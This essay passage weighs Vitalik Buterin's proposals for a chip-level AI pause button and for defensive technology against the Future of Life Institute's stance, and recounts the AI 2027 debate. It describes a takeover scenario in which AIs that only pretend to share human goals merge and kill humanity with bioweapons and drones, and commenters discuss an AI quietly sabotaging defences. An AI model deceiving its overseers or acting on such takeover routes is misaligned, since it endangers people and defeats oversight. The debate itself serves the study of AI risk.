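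The requirement for all three signatures has a price. Suppose each body has a 5% chance in a given year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as a coup, a bribe or a bureaucratic mistake, and that the three chances are independent. The chance of a needless worldwide shutdown is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If any two signatures were enough, the chance of a mistaken pause would be about 0.7%. But a two-signature rule would make a necessary pause harder. If each body had a 60% chance of recognising a real emergency, the three-signature rule would stop the machines 94% of the time and the two-signature rule only 65%. Buterin chose the three-signature rule, which makes sense if he thinks a mistaken pause is much less harmful than a missed one. The owners of data centres would probably disagree, as would hospitals and banks that had come to rely on those data centres.

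A country with its own chip factories could also evade the scheme by making unlocked processors for its army, and the random inspections Buterin proposes might not find them. In his July essay he wrote that military exemptions from a hardware treaty "must not be allowed", and that progress confined to the military might leave the world in more danger than before.

### How far this is from the institute's position

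Aguirre listed compute governance and secure chips among the things FLI supports, and Buterin's pause button clearly belongs to the same family of policies. The two sides therefore agree on more than the March post suggested. They differ mainly over when the limit applies and who operates it. Aguirre wants a lasting limit so that nobody builds AGI, while Buterin would leave developers alone until there were signs of danger and then stop everyone for a year or two. A permanent limit requires an authority to measure what each developer is doing, but Buterin's pause button requires only a weekly yes-or-no decision.

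The same chips could serve both plans. Once factories put a lock in every processor, a government could demand a more selective version, with separate signatures for each customer. Buterin relied on the design to prevent this, but governments can order a new one. His warning about unintended outcomes therefore applies to his own proposal nearly as well as to FLI's.

Buterin was also close to FLI on some legislation. He thought opponents of California's SB 1047, which FLI supported, were wrong to call it a threat to open source, because it covered only very expensive models. His own objection was that a rule based on training cost would soon go out of date, and he noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million. In July 2025 he welcomed the defeat of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which FLI had also opposed, and endorsed transparency rules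 for AI companies.

His 2023 essay contains an early version of FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Buterin had run nine polls on social media asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let one organisation monopolise it for that long, and the majority chose delay every time. The samples were small and most respondents presumably followed him or his friends, so the polls are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. But the results led him to ask whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing, especially if the law also required developers to publish any models it still allowed. FLI has since campaigned for the ban without the publishing requirement.

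Buterin's and FLI's hopes for the distant future differ more. Buterin does not expect ordinary humans to stay in charge of superintelligent machines for long, and he does not want people to become the machines' pets. He would prefer to connect human brains to computers more and more closely, and perhaps one day to copy minds into them. FLI's declaration condemns people who want to alter or replace humanity. Buterin does hope to alter humans, but he is hardly the intended target because he wants to keep them in control.

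### Whether the defences could hold

Offensive technology may improve faster than defensive technology. Buterin's 2023 essay gives several examples of people solving problems that technology had created, including smog and the hole in the ozone layer. In each case people had decades to notice the damage and repair it, but an engineered virus might kill too many people for the survivors to make a second attempt.

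In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin answered that defence does not have to win everywhere, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Cannons defeated castles, but they did not make war easier for attackers in every respect. The point is fair for wars between countries, where a state that loses its walls can still use diplomacy or a bigger army. It is less convincing for separate routes to the same disaster, since a perfectly secure computer does not protect its owner from a biological virus. He gave a better answer in 2025, arguing that defences that might only partly work could still deter an AI that already has a comfortable position in the world, because it risks losing that position if an attack goes wrong.

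He developed this in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, AI systems that only pretend to share human goals merge into one called Consensus-1. In 2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts the survivors with drones. Buterin thought the scenario gave the leading AI enormous new powers while leaving everyone else's capabilities unchanged. If one AI could cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-best AI could surely install lamps and air filters.

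Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered the essay point by point and agreed with a surprising amount of it. He thought a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario, that hostility to open-source AI was becoming riskier, and that building one dominant AI was not the only way forward. But he did not believe a friendly second-best AI would exist. In the scenario, nobody has learned how to make AI loyal to anyone, and the leading companies have absorbed or outcompeted their rivals. People who wanted protective devices would be asking the system that plans to kill them, and it could make sure the devices did not work.

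Kokotajlo also objected to Buterin's slogan that people should "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because it is impractical for everyone to wear body armour all day. With superintelligence, he thought, the most powerful systems at any moment have to be trustworthy, even if some weaker ones are not. Surviving the first attack would not be enough, because France could have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose to an army of robots built in America and China.

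In the comments, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any that people could list and prepare for. Tom Davidson, another researcher, was more hopeful and suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had left out an excellent idea, that would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo replied that people would argue endlessly about whether the omission was sinister, and that the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that threatened it.

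They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson answered that factories and robots take years to build, even for a very clever planner, so six months might not matter much. The history of large construction projects supports Davidson's view, though the scenario assumes that AI has made such projects much faster.

Buterin had already conceded that defence is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo thinks that is the likely outcome, while Buterin thinks people can still avoid it. Buterin also said that his arguments get stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, so anyone who expects it within a year or two should give them less weight. Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own version of the scenario, showing year by year who builds the defences and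 why the hostile AI fails to stop them. The request was reasonable because a list of technologies doesn't show the order in which people would have to build them.

### Who would install the filters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, made a simpler objection under Kokotajlo's post. Chatbots had been drawing some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. Inventing a defence is often easier than getting people to use it, and governments had not paid for large-scale defences even after Covid.

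Buterin hopes that several things can help. People who own cryptocurrency already face constant attacks from thieves, so they make willing early users of secure devices. Liability would push companies to buy protection. For projects that benefit everyone and earn little money, he has promoted quadratic funding, a way of sharing out donations that favours projects with many supporters. If n people give amounts c₁ to cₙ, the project receives

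(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and a central fund makes up the difference. A hundred people who give $1 each would bring their project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 would bring only $100. Buterin admitted that these rounds can turn into popularity contests, in which useful work that nobody sees gets nothing.

None of this is likely to put clean air in most of the world's classrooms. At a hypothetical price of $500 a room, $40 million would equip 80,000 rooms, less than one for each of the more than 100,000 schools in the United States alone. Legislators would have to change building codes and vote for the money. Buterin wrote that "we can stop airborne pathogens with clean air" in the way people once stopped cholera with clean water, Blockworks reported in *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*. But cities got clean water because governments taxed people, borrowed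 heavily and dug up the streets, usually after long political fights.

Buterin also wrote in the 2023 essay that the ozone layer is recovering because of international agreements like the Montreal Protocol. He credited such successes to deliberate action, coordinated through public discussion and culture, which is close to the "cultural and political action" he criticised FLI for in 2026. He could fairly answer that a campaign for air filters has a specific goal and gives nobody much power, whereas a campaign against AI in general might lead to almost any law. That is a good way to distinguish good political campaigns from bad ones, but it isn't a reason to avoid politics.

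His pause button would need the biggest campaign of all, and it would have to start early because chips made before locks were required would not have them. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year and the old chips kept running, they would still supply a quarter of it after two years and an eighth after three, so the button could not cut computing power by 90% until the fourth year. Campaigners would have to persuade the United States, China and the main chip-making countries to require the locks years before the emergency, when most voters and nearly all of the industry would see no need for them.
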